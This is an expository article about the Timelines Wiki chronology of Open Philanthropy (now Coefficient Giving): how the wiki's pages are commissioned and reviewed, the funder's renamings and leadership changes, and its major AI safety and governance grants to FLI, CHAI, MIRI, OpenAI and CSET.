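# The Timelines Wiki chronology of Open Philanthropy and its AI grants

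## What the timeline is and how it is made

The Timeline of Open Philanthropy, a page on the chronology website Timelines Wiki, presents the organisation's history as a table of dated events. Open Philanthropy is a grantmaking organisation in San Francisco that began in late 2011 as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It separated from GiveWell in 2017 and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to its entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement.

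Issa Rice hosts Timelines Wiki, Vipul Naik pays for most of the writing, and Sebastian Sanchez has done most of it. Naik publishes a log of the payments, *Contract work (all tasks) for Vipul Naik*, so the price of most pages is public. By 27 March 2024 the log listed 947 tasks worth $118,191.63, including a few that other people paid for. A little over half of the money went to creating or expanding timelines.

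The project started on Wikipedia. From 2015 Naik paid a small group of people to write articles there, including timelines of companies and diseases, but Wikipedia's other editors did not always want the results. By September 2016 a timeline of Valve Corporation had met a "deletion fate", in the log's wording. In February 2017 an editor removed a table of grants that Rice had added to the article on the Laura and John Arnold Foundation. Such friction probably explains why the project moved to a new wiki. Naik shut down the paid Wikipedia work in early March 2017, and on 20 March logged $200 to Rice for migrating "a bunch of timelines" to the new site. At least one page, Rice's *Timeline of effective altruism* (2017), is slightly older than that payment, with a date of 12 March.

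Naik and Rice were tracking Open Philanthropy's individual grants for about a year before the wiki existed. Rice wrote the funder's Wikipedia article for $100 in March 2016. From April 2016 to February 2017, he updated tables of grants by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures at the end of each month, usually for $5 plus $5 per new grant, up to $50. Naik paid $517 for the eleven updates.

### The parts of a page

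The more developed pages on the wiki share a layout. They start with sample questions a reader might have, sometimes with a guide to the rows that answer them. The "big picture" follows, with a short table of periods and often a summary by year. The "full timeline" is the main table, with one dated and sourced event per row. Charts show, for example, how often people looked up the subject on Wikipedia or searched for it on Google.

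A row typically gives the year, the month or day, the type of event and a few sentences of detail with footnotes. Editors add other columns when a subject needs them. Sanchez added a "Domain" column to the OpenAI page in 2020 to sort its research, and in 2022 added a country column to the page on GiveDirectly, a charity that makes cash transfers.

The history of GiveWell on Timelines Wiki has rows that are relevant to Open Philanthropy. One from early 2013, of the type "Publication", reads in full: "GiveWell's 2012 Review and Plan is published." Another, from June 2013, records a $20,000 grant from Good Ventures to GiveWell for research into the history of philanthropy and into funding opportunities in policy. Open Philanthropy was then called GiveWell Labs and was still part of GiveWell, so the grant belongs to the early history of both organisations. Sanchez's *Timeline of GiveWell* (2017)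 continues this history through to the independent Open Philanthropy Project. Both pages are therefore useful for the years before 2017.

### Which events get a row

The table for a funder that makes hundreds of grants could grow indefinitely. Timelines Wiki's *Inclusion criteria for full timeline in timelines* gives general guidance on what to include but leaves the exact rule to each page.

An editor who follows the guidance first decides what the page is for. It might record every new organisation in a field, for example, or only events at the large ones. The editor then looks for kinds of events that are easy to generate in bulk, such as staff arrivals and departures, blog posts, and a foundation's grants. If another site handles such a series better, most of it can stay off the page. Staff moves go to Org Watch, a sister site about who works where, and full lists of donations go to the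 Donations List Website, Naik's public database. Some series get their own compact table on the timeline page, as the version history of Bitcoin's main software did.

Editors should start thinking about stopping when a timeline reaches 300 rows. The soft upper bound is 500, because readers cannot take in much more and browsers struggle with very long pages. Editors can split a longer history into several timelines.

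The obvious way to filter a foundation's timeline is by minimum grant size. As of August 2022, the minimum for individual grants in the Gates Foundation timeline was $50 million. Timelines of organisations that receive money follow a looser rule. They include a donation if it was large enough to matter to the recipient or significant for another reason, such as the commentary that came with it or its effect on other donors. Editors can also filter by stage in an organisation's life, including its founding but leaving out later adjustments.

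The wiki's editors deliberately collect events that an organisation would leave out of its own history, such as the registration of its website, its first blog post, the start of a mailing list, and its first mention of a subject that later became important. The GiveWell page has rows for early blog posts in which the staff began to identify relevant organisations and work out ideas that guided them for years. Such posts help to date an idea, since an official announcement usually comes long after people have started thinking about it.

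Coefficient Giving tells its own history in retrospect and in terms of its purpose. It says its aim "from the beginning" was to build a model of giving that others could use, and that in 2013 it began to move beyond global health towards topics such as catastrophic risks. A Timelines Wiki editor would instead want the first post or published conversation on catastrophic risks, with its date, whether or not it fell in 2013.

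The weakness of "firsts" is that each is only the earliest instance somebody found. On a page about cognitive biases, Rice noticed two rows that were both described as the first use of a term. Sanchez replied on Timelines Wiki that one was the first reference and the other the first use in psychology, and offered to delete the older row.

Under the guidance, the timeline would include a September 2015 post on Open Philanthropy's blog in which Holden Karnofsky described how it hired its first programme officer for a specific cause. The hire involved only one salary, but it marks the organisation's shift from generalists who surveyed many causes towards specialists who ran one. There would be less reason to give later programme officers a row, and most other hires would be recorded in Org Watch.

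The timeline would normally leave out the three-year, $30,000 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university research groups, for the Algorithmic Alignment Group led by Dylan Hadfield-Menell. The grant is small, opened no new field for the funder, and fits naturally in a database of donations. Size alone doesn't decide whether a grant is included, as the $20,000 grant on the GiveWell page shows. This grant would deserve a row if it had been Open Philanthropy's first for AI safety.

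The Gates threshold of $50 million would fit this timeline poorly. It would exclude Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, which drew public comment at once, including a Facebook post that Naik, in *Open Philanthropy Project*, dates to 31 March of that year. Leaving that grant out of a history of the funder would be hard to defend. An editor needs either a much lower threshold or an exception for grants that people argued about, and applying that exception requires judgement.

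In practice, editors often work without written inclusion criteria. Rice finished the first paid version of the page on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety, in July 2017. Timelines Wiki's *Talk:Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2024) shows that Naik was still asking a contributor to write down the page's inclusion criteria in September 2024, and again that December.

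### Commissioning, payment and review

Timelines Wiki has working lists of ideas for pages. One list includes suggestions for expanding the timeline of mobile telephony, such as calls over Wi-Fi, with ticks next to those already done. Another entry has a reminder to ask Rice for feedback.

Naik then agrees a sum with the contributor and logs it against a particular version of the page, with its size in bytes and usually its number of rows. There is no fixed tariff, but size clearly anchors the price. The note on one malaria timeline explains that the payment is "higher than normal for a timeline of this size" because Sanchez was trying out a new format. The first payments for some pages close to Open Philanthropy's interests look like this:

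| Timeline | Author | Date | Payment | Rows | Per row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Rice | October 2017 | $170 | 83 | $2.05 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Rice | February 2018 | $50 | 19 | $2.63 |
| GiveWell | Sanchez | March 2018 | $240 | 73 | $3.29 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Rice | March 2018 | $300 | 150 | $2.00 |
| OpenAI | Rice | May 2018 | $100 | 37 | $2.70 |
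| Center for Human-Compatible AI | Rice | May 2018 | $30 | 11 | $2.73 |

Naik paid for all of these except the Future of Humanity Institute page, which Alex Flint commissioned. A contributor paid two or three dollars a row is unlikely to conduct interviews or request documents, and will mostly use what is already online and easy to cite. For a funder, that means blog posts, press coverage and its own grant pages.

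In May 2020, for example, Sanchez received $200 for expanding the GiveWell page from 74 rows to 169. He also replaced four sample questions with ten that had answer guides, split the big picture section into a general overview and highlights by year, and added charts. Naik made the final edits.

A page may barely change between paid expansions. The GiveWell page was 52,050 bytes long after a $10 update in April 2018 and, according to the log, was the same length when work began in May 2020. The OpenAI page had 103 rows after an expansion in May 2020 and still had 103 when Sanchez began the next one, which he finished in August 2023. It seems nobody extended its main table during those three years, which included the release of ChatGPT. A gap in a page's later rows may simply mean that nobody had commissioned an update.

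Writers don't always finish their commissions. Rice was going to write 60 rows on the history of private foundations for $90, but lost interest after 15 and settled for $18.

The payment log has no entry up to March 2024 for creating or expanding a Timeline of Open Philanthropy. In 2021 Naik paid Sanchez for several hundred charts across "multiple pages", and some of those could have gone on this one, but that wouldn't show who wrote the text. Naik, who edits the wiki as well as paying for it, may have written it, or the author may be an unpaid volunteer or someone paid after the log ends. Sanchez wrote most of the other pages, but that is not enough reason to credit him with this one.

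Reviews are public and take place on each page's discussion page. In July 2024 Naik reviewed the timeline of Our World in Data, a website of global statistics, first as a whole and then line by line (Timelines Wiki, *Talk:Timeline of Our World in Data*, 2024). Naik noticed that the summary dated the site's launch to May 2014 while the full timeline dated it to June, and Sanchez marked the point as dealt with. Naik also asked how the site could have published articles before its own launch. Sanchez could not find where they had first appeared and suggested leaving the item pending. Naik then compared the page with the Wikipedia article and a chronology from ChatGPT, and found little missing from it. This is a reasonable way to catch a missing famous event, but it is much less useful for obscure ones, which Wikipedia and ChatGPT are likely to miss as well.

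The discussion page also holds surplus rows. One contains only the fact that Lars Yencken joined the Our World in Data team in May 2021, with a LinkedIn profile as the source.

Naik's comments on the MIRI page in 2024 were harsher. Naik found many of the details "a bit LLM-y", with a "triumphalist PR tone", and thought too few rows recorded how an initiative turned out. Naik also wanted a year-by-year summary, with the money MIRI received from cryptocurrency donors and Open Philanthropy as the highlight of 2017. A reviewer this interested in Open Philanthropy will have some influence on how prominent it is across the wiki.

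### Naik's relation to Open Philanthropy

Naik keeps a public list of dealings with Open Philanthropy, which includes repeated commentary on the organisation but no job there or grant from it. Besides the post on the OpenAI grant, Naik wrote on Facebook in August 2017 about a change in Open Philanthropy's policy on disclosing relationships with grantees, and in November about its reasons for a grant to MIRI. According to the log, Naik also paid Rice $74 to copy the organisation's predictions to PredictionBook, a site for recording forecasts.

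Two exchanges took place on Open Philanthropy's blog. In May 2016 Naik commented on a case study about the founding of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, an American think tank. Karnofsky replied in June, after two follow-up emails that Naik thinks may not have been necessary. Derek Hopf, who worked on grants and content at Open Philanthropy, answered an October 2017 comment on an open thread.

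There are looser financial ties through the wider effective altruism movement. The Future Fund, a grant programme financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid Sanchez $5,140 through its regranting scheme for five timelines, at one and a half to two times Naik's usual price. In 2019 the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which received the $30,000 grant, paid Rice $593.85 to help the Future of Humanity Institute with recruitment. These sums are too small to buy anyone's loyalty. Bias is more likely in the choice of subjects, because people who have followed Open Philanthropy since 2016 will tend to add rows about the issues they argued about at the time, such as disclosure policy and the MIRI grant.

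## From GiveWell Labs to Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy has had four names, and its staff announced most of the big changes on a blog that is still online. Some dates are still hard to settle, because its chief executive has counted its age from three different years and several events that seem to need only one row in a chronology have more than one date.

### GiveWell meets Good Ventures

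Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who founded GiveWell in 2007, met Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz in early 2011. Tuna was on GiveWell's board by April, according to *GiveWell and Good Ventures* (Karnofsky, 2012).

GiveWell Labs followed on 8 September. In *Announcing GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2011) planned to give it about a quarter of GiveWell's research time and to free it from two constraints. GiveWell normally declared in advance which kinds of charity it would consider, and it had to recommend charities without knowing how much donors would then give them. GiveWell Labs could consider anything, and donors had already committed at least $1 million to whatever it chose.

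Karnofsky did not name those donors, so an editor couldn't cite the launch post as a source for the partnership with Good Ventures, which the EA Forum dates to the same year. Karnofsky described the partnership much more clearly in June 2012, when he wrote that GiveWell and Good Ventures now planned to "act as a single team" where their interests overlapped. They shared a list of priorities and a process for handling funding requests, but each controlled its own money. The launch and the partnership each deserve a separate row in the timeline.

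It is also unclear how much the meeting contributed to the launch. Coefficient Giving's *Our History* says the meeting "led to the creation of GiveWell Labs". But GiveWell told its board in 2012 that it had been considering funding individual projects as early as February 2011, and that its doubts about its old criteria had grown independently of Good Ventures. The board paper was written much closer to the events, although GiveWell had some reason to stress its independence from a large donor. GiveWell probably had the idea first and found it more practical once there was a prospect of money.

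### A brand, then a company

GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project on 20 August 2014. In *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*, Karnofsky (2014) explained that "open" meant both open to many causes and open about the work. GiveWell and Good Ventures wanted a name that didn't belong to either of them, and GiveWell wanted some distance between its evidence-backed charities and a project that was becoming very different. But the Project was "currently only a brand", and its staff still formally belonged to GiveWell or Good Ventures. Good Ventures' *Introducing the Open Philanthropy Project* likewise described the new name as a better way to communicate rather than a change in process.

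The GiveWell page on Timelines Wiki dates the renaming to August 2014 but doesn't give the day. The row is classified as "Organization", which is a little misleading for a brand.

The legal separation has at least four dates. GiveWell's board approved the terms on 25 April 2017, the sale of assets closed on 31 May, the new arrangement took effect on 1 June, and Karnofsky announced the separation on 12 June. The wiki's GiveWell page sensibly uses 1 June.

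GiveWell sold the assets for $2.65 million, and 15 employees, including Karnofsky, moved to the new company. About nine others stayed at GiveWell but continued to do some work for both. Tuna, Karnofsky and Hassenfeld took no part in the GiveWell board's decisions on the sale because all three would help govern the buyer.

By 2016, most staff already worked on only one of the two projects. Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, added that Open Philanthropy's more debatable grants could damage GiveWell's reputation for being thorough and fairly uncontroversial. The new organization was a limited liability company rather than a charity, so it lost tax deductions on its running costs, but its staff could more freely recommend investments, lobbying groups and perhaps even political contributions.

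### Three founding years

Alexander Berger, who co-founded GiveWell Labs with Karnofsky and now runs the organisation, has acknowledged that its age depends on the starting point. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) gave its age that year as "seven, ten, or thirteen". A year later, in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) settled on ten, which makes 2014 the founding year.

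On substance, 2014 is the weakest choice of founding year, because only the name changed then. The work and some of the people go back to 2011, and the separate employer, board and finances date from 2017. The best argument for 2014 is that the public first saw something distinct from GiveWell that year.

The first grant doesn't give a clear starting date either. Coefficient Giving's new home page shows a dot for every grant, starting in July 2012. But *Guest post from Cari Tuna* had already announced $750,000 from Good Ventures to GiveWell's two top-ranked charities in the 2011 giving season. Those gifts followed GiveWell's ordinary recommendations, so they fit better in a history of Good Ventures.

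A timeline can have three rows, but the choice of founding date matters more when people use it to explain something else. Someone preparing a video on the history of effective altruism asked online why charts of the funder's spending showed no jump in 2017, when a new billionaire-backed organisation had supposedly arrived. One person replied that spending did jump that year, from about $150 million to $300 million, and pointed out that Good Ventures had been giving through the partnership for years.

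According to Karnofsky, the new company would employ the staff but not make grants directly. The money would still come mainly through Good Ventures or donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose owners suggest where the money goes. This is the stronger reason why the legal separation is a poor explanation for the doubling in 2017.

### How it chose causes

Open Philanthropy thought the choice of cause might well be the most important step, whereas many funders pick causes out of personal passion and only then become analytical. It judged causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. Coefficient Giving (2025), as the organisation is now called, describes importance as how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness depends on how much philanthropic money the problem already attracts, and tractability depends on how much more progress such money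 could buy.

Lead poisoning did well on all three. It causes around a million deaths a year, but philanthropists were spending only $10 million to $15 million on it, less than 1% of the funding for malaria or tuberculosis. There was also evidence that the problem was solvable. After Bangladesh's food safety authority acted against lead in turmeric, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%.

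In the early years, the staff applied these criteria in stages. They started with "shallow" and "medium-depth" investigations of many causes. As GiveWell explained in an update on Labs, they then moved to "deep dives" into a few, which were likely to involve grants. In a medium-depth investigation of geoengineering, the use of large-scale interventions to limit climate change, they found a small field with no major funder. This suggests that the field was neglected but is little evidence of whether it was tractable.

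The wiki's GiveWell page dates the geoengineering write-up to September 2014, but the blog post cited in its footnote is from October 2013. If the wiki's date is wrong, it makes an exploratory study appear to come after the renaming instead of before it.

Neglectedness can also change quickly, as it did in late 2022 when the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX ended the Future Fund. Where data are poor, Berger and colleagues assume that the good done in a field grows with the logarithm of its total funding. The value of an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to total funding, so halving the funding doubles the value of the next dollar. They had expected the Future Fund to give tens of billions of dollars to reduce global catastrophic risks. Its end cut their forecast of the field's funding by more than half, so an extra grant looked more than twice as cost-effective.

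That calculation depends on the forecast, which Berger admits was very wrong. The grants had always been more valuable than the staff thought.

Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because of a drop in Meta's share price. This was one reason it roughly doubled its standard for new global health grants. Each dollar now had to do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone who earned $50,000 a year, which Berger equates to about $50 for an extra year of healthy life.

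### The sequence of focus areas

An exact starting date is hard to give for most areas, because exploration, first grants and a formal programme could be years apart. Criminal justice reform has an unusually clear ending. *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization* (Robinson and Berger, 2021) announced the programme's departure after six years and more than $130 million in grants. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* lists the major areas in the middle of the period. An update from Good Ventures covers some cuts in 2024.

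| Date | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Staff begin to explore global catastrophic risks and scientific research | Coefficient Giving |
| 2015 | Support begins for AI safety and for campaigns to build more housing | Berger |
| 2019 | Major areas are AI risks, biosecurity, criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare, scientific research and effective altruism | Karnofsky |
| November 2021 | Criminal justice reform leaves to become Just Impact | Robinson and Berger |
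| 2023 | Global health R&D, global public health policy and innovation policy bring the total to 12 | Berger |
| June 2024 | Good Ventures leaves several sub-causes worth under 5% of its yearly grantmaking | Good Ventures |
| 2024 | Forecasting and the Lead Exposure Action Fund begin | Berger |
| 2025 | The Abundance & Growth Fund begins | Coefficient Giving |
| November 2025 | All programmes become funds that other donors can join | Coefficient Giving |

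Lead exposure could have several rows in the chronology. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that Open Philanthropy had identified it as a possible area in 2019 but was slow to act, partly because it was waiting for more data. Open Philanthropy made grants on lead before starting its public health policy programme in 2023, which included lead among its four subjects, and it launched a dedicated fund a year later. The 2024 row alone doesn't show the five years of hesitation, which Tuna regrets.

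Some apparent additions may just be renamed programmes. In early 2025 Berger was about to announce the head of a programme on economic growth in low- and middle-income countries, with at least $30 million to spend over three years. By November the organisation was using the name "Global Growth". The Effective Giving & Careers Fund sounds very similar to an older effective altruism programme, which supported career advice and fundraising for effective charities. The current funds cover more than a dozen causes, including biosecurity, air quality and farm animal welfare.

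### More donors and another name

The Open Philanthropy Project shortened its name to Open Philanthropy in late 2019, or "around December" according to the EA Forum. A newsletter dated 10 October (Open Philanthropy, 2019) still had the longer name, so the change probably came in the last twelve weeks of the year. A timeline should mark the date as approximate.

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, mainly because it was working with a growing number of donors other than Good Ventures. For most of its history the staff had worked mainly for Good Ventures, and many outsiders thought the two were the same organisation. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), Coefficient Giving's communications director adds that people often confused Open Philanthropy with better-known organisations. The word "open" had also become less accurate. In 2014 the staff published notes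 from nearly every conversation with an expert and wrote candidly about the possible downsides of new hires, but they found this hard to keep up as the organisation grew.

In February 2025, the leadership team decided to change the name only if it found one it loved. A naming agency then proposed Coefficient Giving. A coefficient multiplies whatever is next to it, "co" suggests collaboration, and "efficient" refers to cost-effectiveness.

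The organization wanted to work with other donors long before it took the name Coefficient Giving. Within days of launching GiveWell Labs, Karnofsky (2011) wrote in *Why GiveWell Labs?* that its aims included advising seven-figure donors. In April 2015 Open Philanthropy announced a co-funding partnership with Kaitlyn Trigger and Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram. Its work with other donors began in earnest in 2024.

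Other donors supplied about 15% of the money that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, or over $100 million. By November 2025, the figure for that year was more than double that amount. The Chronicle of Philanthropy puts the total for the two years at more than $300 million, mostly for global health. The organisation also began seeking smaller donors. In March 2025 it typically advised people who wanted recommendations for at least $1 million a year, and by November it was inviting those who gave over $250,000.

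### Changes at the top

Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy alone from its independence in 2017 until 2021, when he asked Berger to become co-chief executive. Karnofsky took AI, biosecurity and other long-term concerns, according to an older EA Forum entry, *Open Philanthropy*, and Berger took global health and farm animals. Karnofsky then decided to work on AI risk full-time, and Berger became sole chief executive in July 2023.

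Karnofsky's departure needs a separate row because he stayed on as Director of AI Strategy until April 2024. Open Philanthropy announced in its newsletter that he was joining Carnegie California, a branch of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, as a visiting scholar. In 2025 he moved to the AI company Anthropic.

The AI programme had no single full-time head at first. In its plans for 2017, Open Philanthropy assigned Daniel Dewey to it full-time and Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead and Helen Toner part-time. By October 2023, Ajeya Cotra led the technical work and a separate team handled governance and policy. By March 2024, Howie Lempel, an early employee who had returned after seven years away, was interim head of all the work on catastrophic risks. Emily Oehlsen, who had previously led the other half of the organisation, global health and wellbeing, took over biosecurity in mid-2024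 and AI in March 2025, by which time she was also the organisation's president.

By March 2025, only two members of the leadership team, Berger and Oehlsen, had been on it a year earlier. The staff grew from just over 100 to nearly 150 during 2024.

The funders had become more involved too. At first, staff got grants approved by emailing Tuna, but they later made many decisions on their own. In March 2024 Berger warned that Tuna and Moskovitz would again have a say in some of these decisions. Three months later Good Ventures announced the withdrawal from several sub-causes.

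## The main AI safety and governance grants

AI became a priority for Open Philanthropy in two steps, and a chronology could reasonably use either date. After a "shallow" investigation, the staff named AI risk a priority among global catastrophic risks in March 2015, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). In 2016 they moved it near the top of all their priorities, as *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* reported that September. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* gives 2016 as the year AI safety became a focus area. However, 2015 is the better date for the decision to make grants, because the first grant came that August.

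The argument in 2015 was that AI systems might match humans at a wide range of mental tasks this century, which could be extremely good, but that people might misuse the systems or cause a catastrophic accident with them.

In 2016, Karnofsky made the case more precise by estimating at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years. He defined this roughly as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He expected the effects to be mostly positive, but a 10% chance of so large a change, with some risk of global catastrophe, seemed to justify spending a lot of money when few other philanthropists were interested. Open Philanthropy later called this early view "very prescient". One outcome can't confirm a 10% forecast, but the claim that AI might advance fast enough to justify early preparation has held up well.

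The case was weakest on tractability. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger recalls that the early funding felt highly speculative and the field lacked talent and a clear strategy. Open Philanthropy therefore spent much of its early money building the field.

The table lists the main grants by the date they were awarded or announced. Timelines Wiki aims to include a row for most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants on its AI safety page, except for some small or very recent ones. The last column shows which grants also appear in that page's much shorter summary by year.

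| Recipient | Date | Amount | Term | In the yearly summary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | August 2015 | $1,186,000 | One funding round | No |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | August 2016 | $5,555,550 | 5 years | Only the centre's launch |
| MIRI | September 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | No |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30 million | 3 years | Yes |
| MIRI | 2017 | $3.75 million | 3 years | Yes |
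| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | 2019 | $55 million | 5 years | Yes |
| Resolution | July 2026 | Up to $160 million | – | Summary ends in 2023 |

### A research competition and a university centre

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, invited researchers to propose projects on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk was funding the $10 million programme, and FLI planned to award about $6 million in the first round. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* records a contribution from Open Philanthropy equal to about a fifth of that first-round amount.

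This was a sensible way for a newcomer to start, because FLI had already attracted the applicants. Daniel Dewey, who helped FLI run the competition, then became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI. Coefficient Giving's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviewed the projects after a year and a half. FLI also received four general-support grants up to 2019, totalling $550,000, which Open Philanthropy filed under global catastrophic risks rather than AI.

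"Center for Human-Compatible AI" (2016) announced Open Philanthropy's grant to the centre on 29 August 2016. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science, was setting up the centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Open Philanthropy thought an academic centre would help establish AI safety as a field and make it easier for researchers to learn about the subject and work on it. FLI and the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, also funded the centre.

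In January 2021, Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $11,955,246 over another five years, more than twice the original sum. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* describes the grant as funding for more research and student training.

### Two decisions about MIRI

MIRI was much harder to assess. Its main research programme, "agent foundations", dealt with mathematical questions about how a highly reliable AI system should reason, such as how to assign sensible probabilities to logical statements that would take too much computation to check. MIRI worked outside mainstream academia, so few people were clearly qualified to judge its results.

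Open Philanthropy put a lot of work into evaluating a fairly small grant. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and had its own technical advisers review them. It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a full day.

They thought MIRI had made limited progress on an agenda with little potential to reduce risk compared with other work they could fund. They compared its total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, produced transformative AI within 20 years. That scenario now looks much more likely than it did then.

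Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem MIRI was trying to explain, and it worried about the MIRI staff's lack of hands-on experience with machine learning.

Open Philanthropy still had several reasons to give something. As early as 2001, when few others paid attention, MIRI had described in detail the problem of giving AI the right values, and it had helped other useful researchers and projects get started. Its staff had also spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy was unsure of its own verdict. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion, whether or not the work was good. This makes the reviews weaker evidence against MIRI, though a group whose work was poor could have made the same prediction.

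The staff thought they could defend any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year. They chose $500,000 partly to signal that they saw substantial value in MIRI but did not want to meet its full needs. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest to date. A timeline row should mention the staff's reservations, because the amount alone would look like a simple endorsement.

Open Philanthropy renewed the grant sooner than planned, at $1.25 million a year, and now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It did so mainly because a machine learning researcher regarded as outstanding in the field wrote a very positive review of "logical induction", MIRI's method for putting probabilities on unproven mathematical claims. Logical induction was among the five results in 2016, but no outside academic reviewed it then because it was unpublished and MIRI wanted it kept confidential.

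Most of the advisers' arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's work, though it had become more confident that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. That is a lot of weight to put on one review, but it makes sense for a funder willing to accept many failures for an occasional large success. The other reason was that Open Philanthropy had made more AI grants by then, so a large one would no longer look like such a strong endorsement.

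Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records a further grant of $2,652,500 over two years. A committee on support for effective altruism organisations handled it. Another grant followed in 2020.

### OpenAI and the board seat

OpenAI was a non-profit when it approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a larger arrangement, in which it would give $10 million a year in general support and Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work jointly with another director.

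Open Philanthropy (2017) said explicitly that the case for the grant depended on this partnership as well as on what the money would buy. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research.

Open Philanthropy also explained why the grant was so much larger than its other AI grants. It thought that its AI work would matter most if transformative AI came within 20 years, and that a company at the frontier would then probably have far more influence than a group that worked only on safety. It was clearly right about OpenAI's importance.

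Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these serious conflicts of interest. But it relied heavily on its technical advisers when it judged that OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, best fitted the kind of organisation it wanted to work with. Its discussions with other labs and safety groups provided some check on the advice, which was still not independent despite the disclosure.

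Some online critics in 2017 disliked giving OpenAI any money, and some thought Karnofsky was the wrong person for the board. One commenter replied that the board seat at least gave the funder some oversight. Another thought this missed the objection, which was to the idea that the grant's main benefit would be a partnership with OpenAI.

Years later, people were still asking what the seat had achieved. One answer was that it is hard to show how much difference any director makes. That is true, but Open Philanthropy had set itself almost exactly that test, and planned to begin its follow-up by asking whether the partnership had led to concrete changes in OpenAI's activities or in its own thinking. If nobody can tell, the main justification for the grant can't be checked.

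Another commenter described the attitude of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a relaxed invitation to join in, with no pressure to give. If so, OpenAI may not have needed the money badly, and the $30 million bought less leverage than its size suggests.

The three-year term ended in 2020, and Open Philanthropy's list of AI governance grants through late that year shows no second grant to OpenAI. The Amodeis and several colleagues left to start Anthropic, which Timelines Wiki dates to 2021. Karnofsky was no longer on OpenAI's board when it tried and failed to remove Altman in late 2023. The failure is some evidence that board seats gave less control over the company than they seemed to in 2017.

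### CSET and the governance strategy

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, launched in 2019 with the largest of the early governance grants.

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written in late 2020, explains the thinking behind such grants. It defines AI governance broadly, as the norms, laws, politics and institutions that affect how AI turns out. It starts with a success from another field. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for work on the security of Soviet nuclear weapons. The researchers briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a law that helped dismantle more than 7,600 warheads.

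Open Philanthropy struggled to find equally clear goals for AI. Stricter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might move development to countries with lower safety standards. Staff used the term "sign uncertainty" for not knowing whether achieving a goal would do good or harm.

Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 40 − 20 = 20 units, and the cost per unit doubles to $50,000. A funder can therefore accept many grants that achieve nothing, but a modest chance of harm can make a grant much less attractive.

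The strategy had four main parts:

- research into how AI might develop and which policy goals would help, such as work by GovAI, a research group then at Oxford
- research and advocacy for the few goals the staff already favoured, such as better ways to gain high assurance that an advanced system will work safely
- scholarships, career advice and other ways to bring capable people into the field
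- training and advice for governments and companies, which included the grant to CSET

Open Philanthropy's grant to CSET was meant to give governments better information on matters such as technological competition between great powers. CSET could do this without sharing Open Philanthropy's views about transformative AI. Timelines Wiki describes the centre as focused on "AI safety and other security risks", which makes its purpose sound closer to MIRI's than it was.

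The post's appendix lists 37 grants from 2015 to 2020 with at least some connection to governance, 17 of them from 2020. For 22 of the 37, the staff guessed that more than 90% of the money supported governance. They put the OpenAI grant between 35% and 90%, so it belongs in a history of both safety and governance work.

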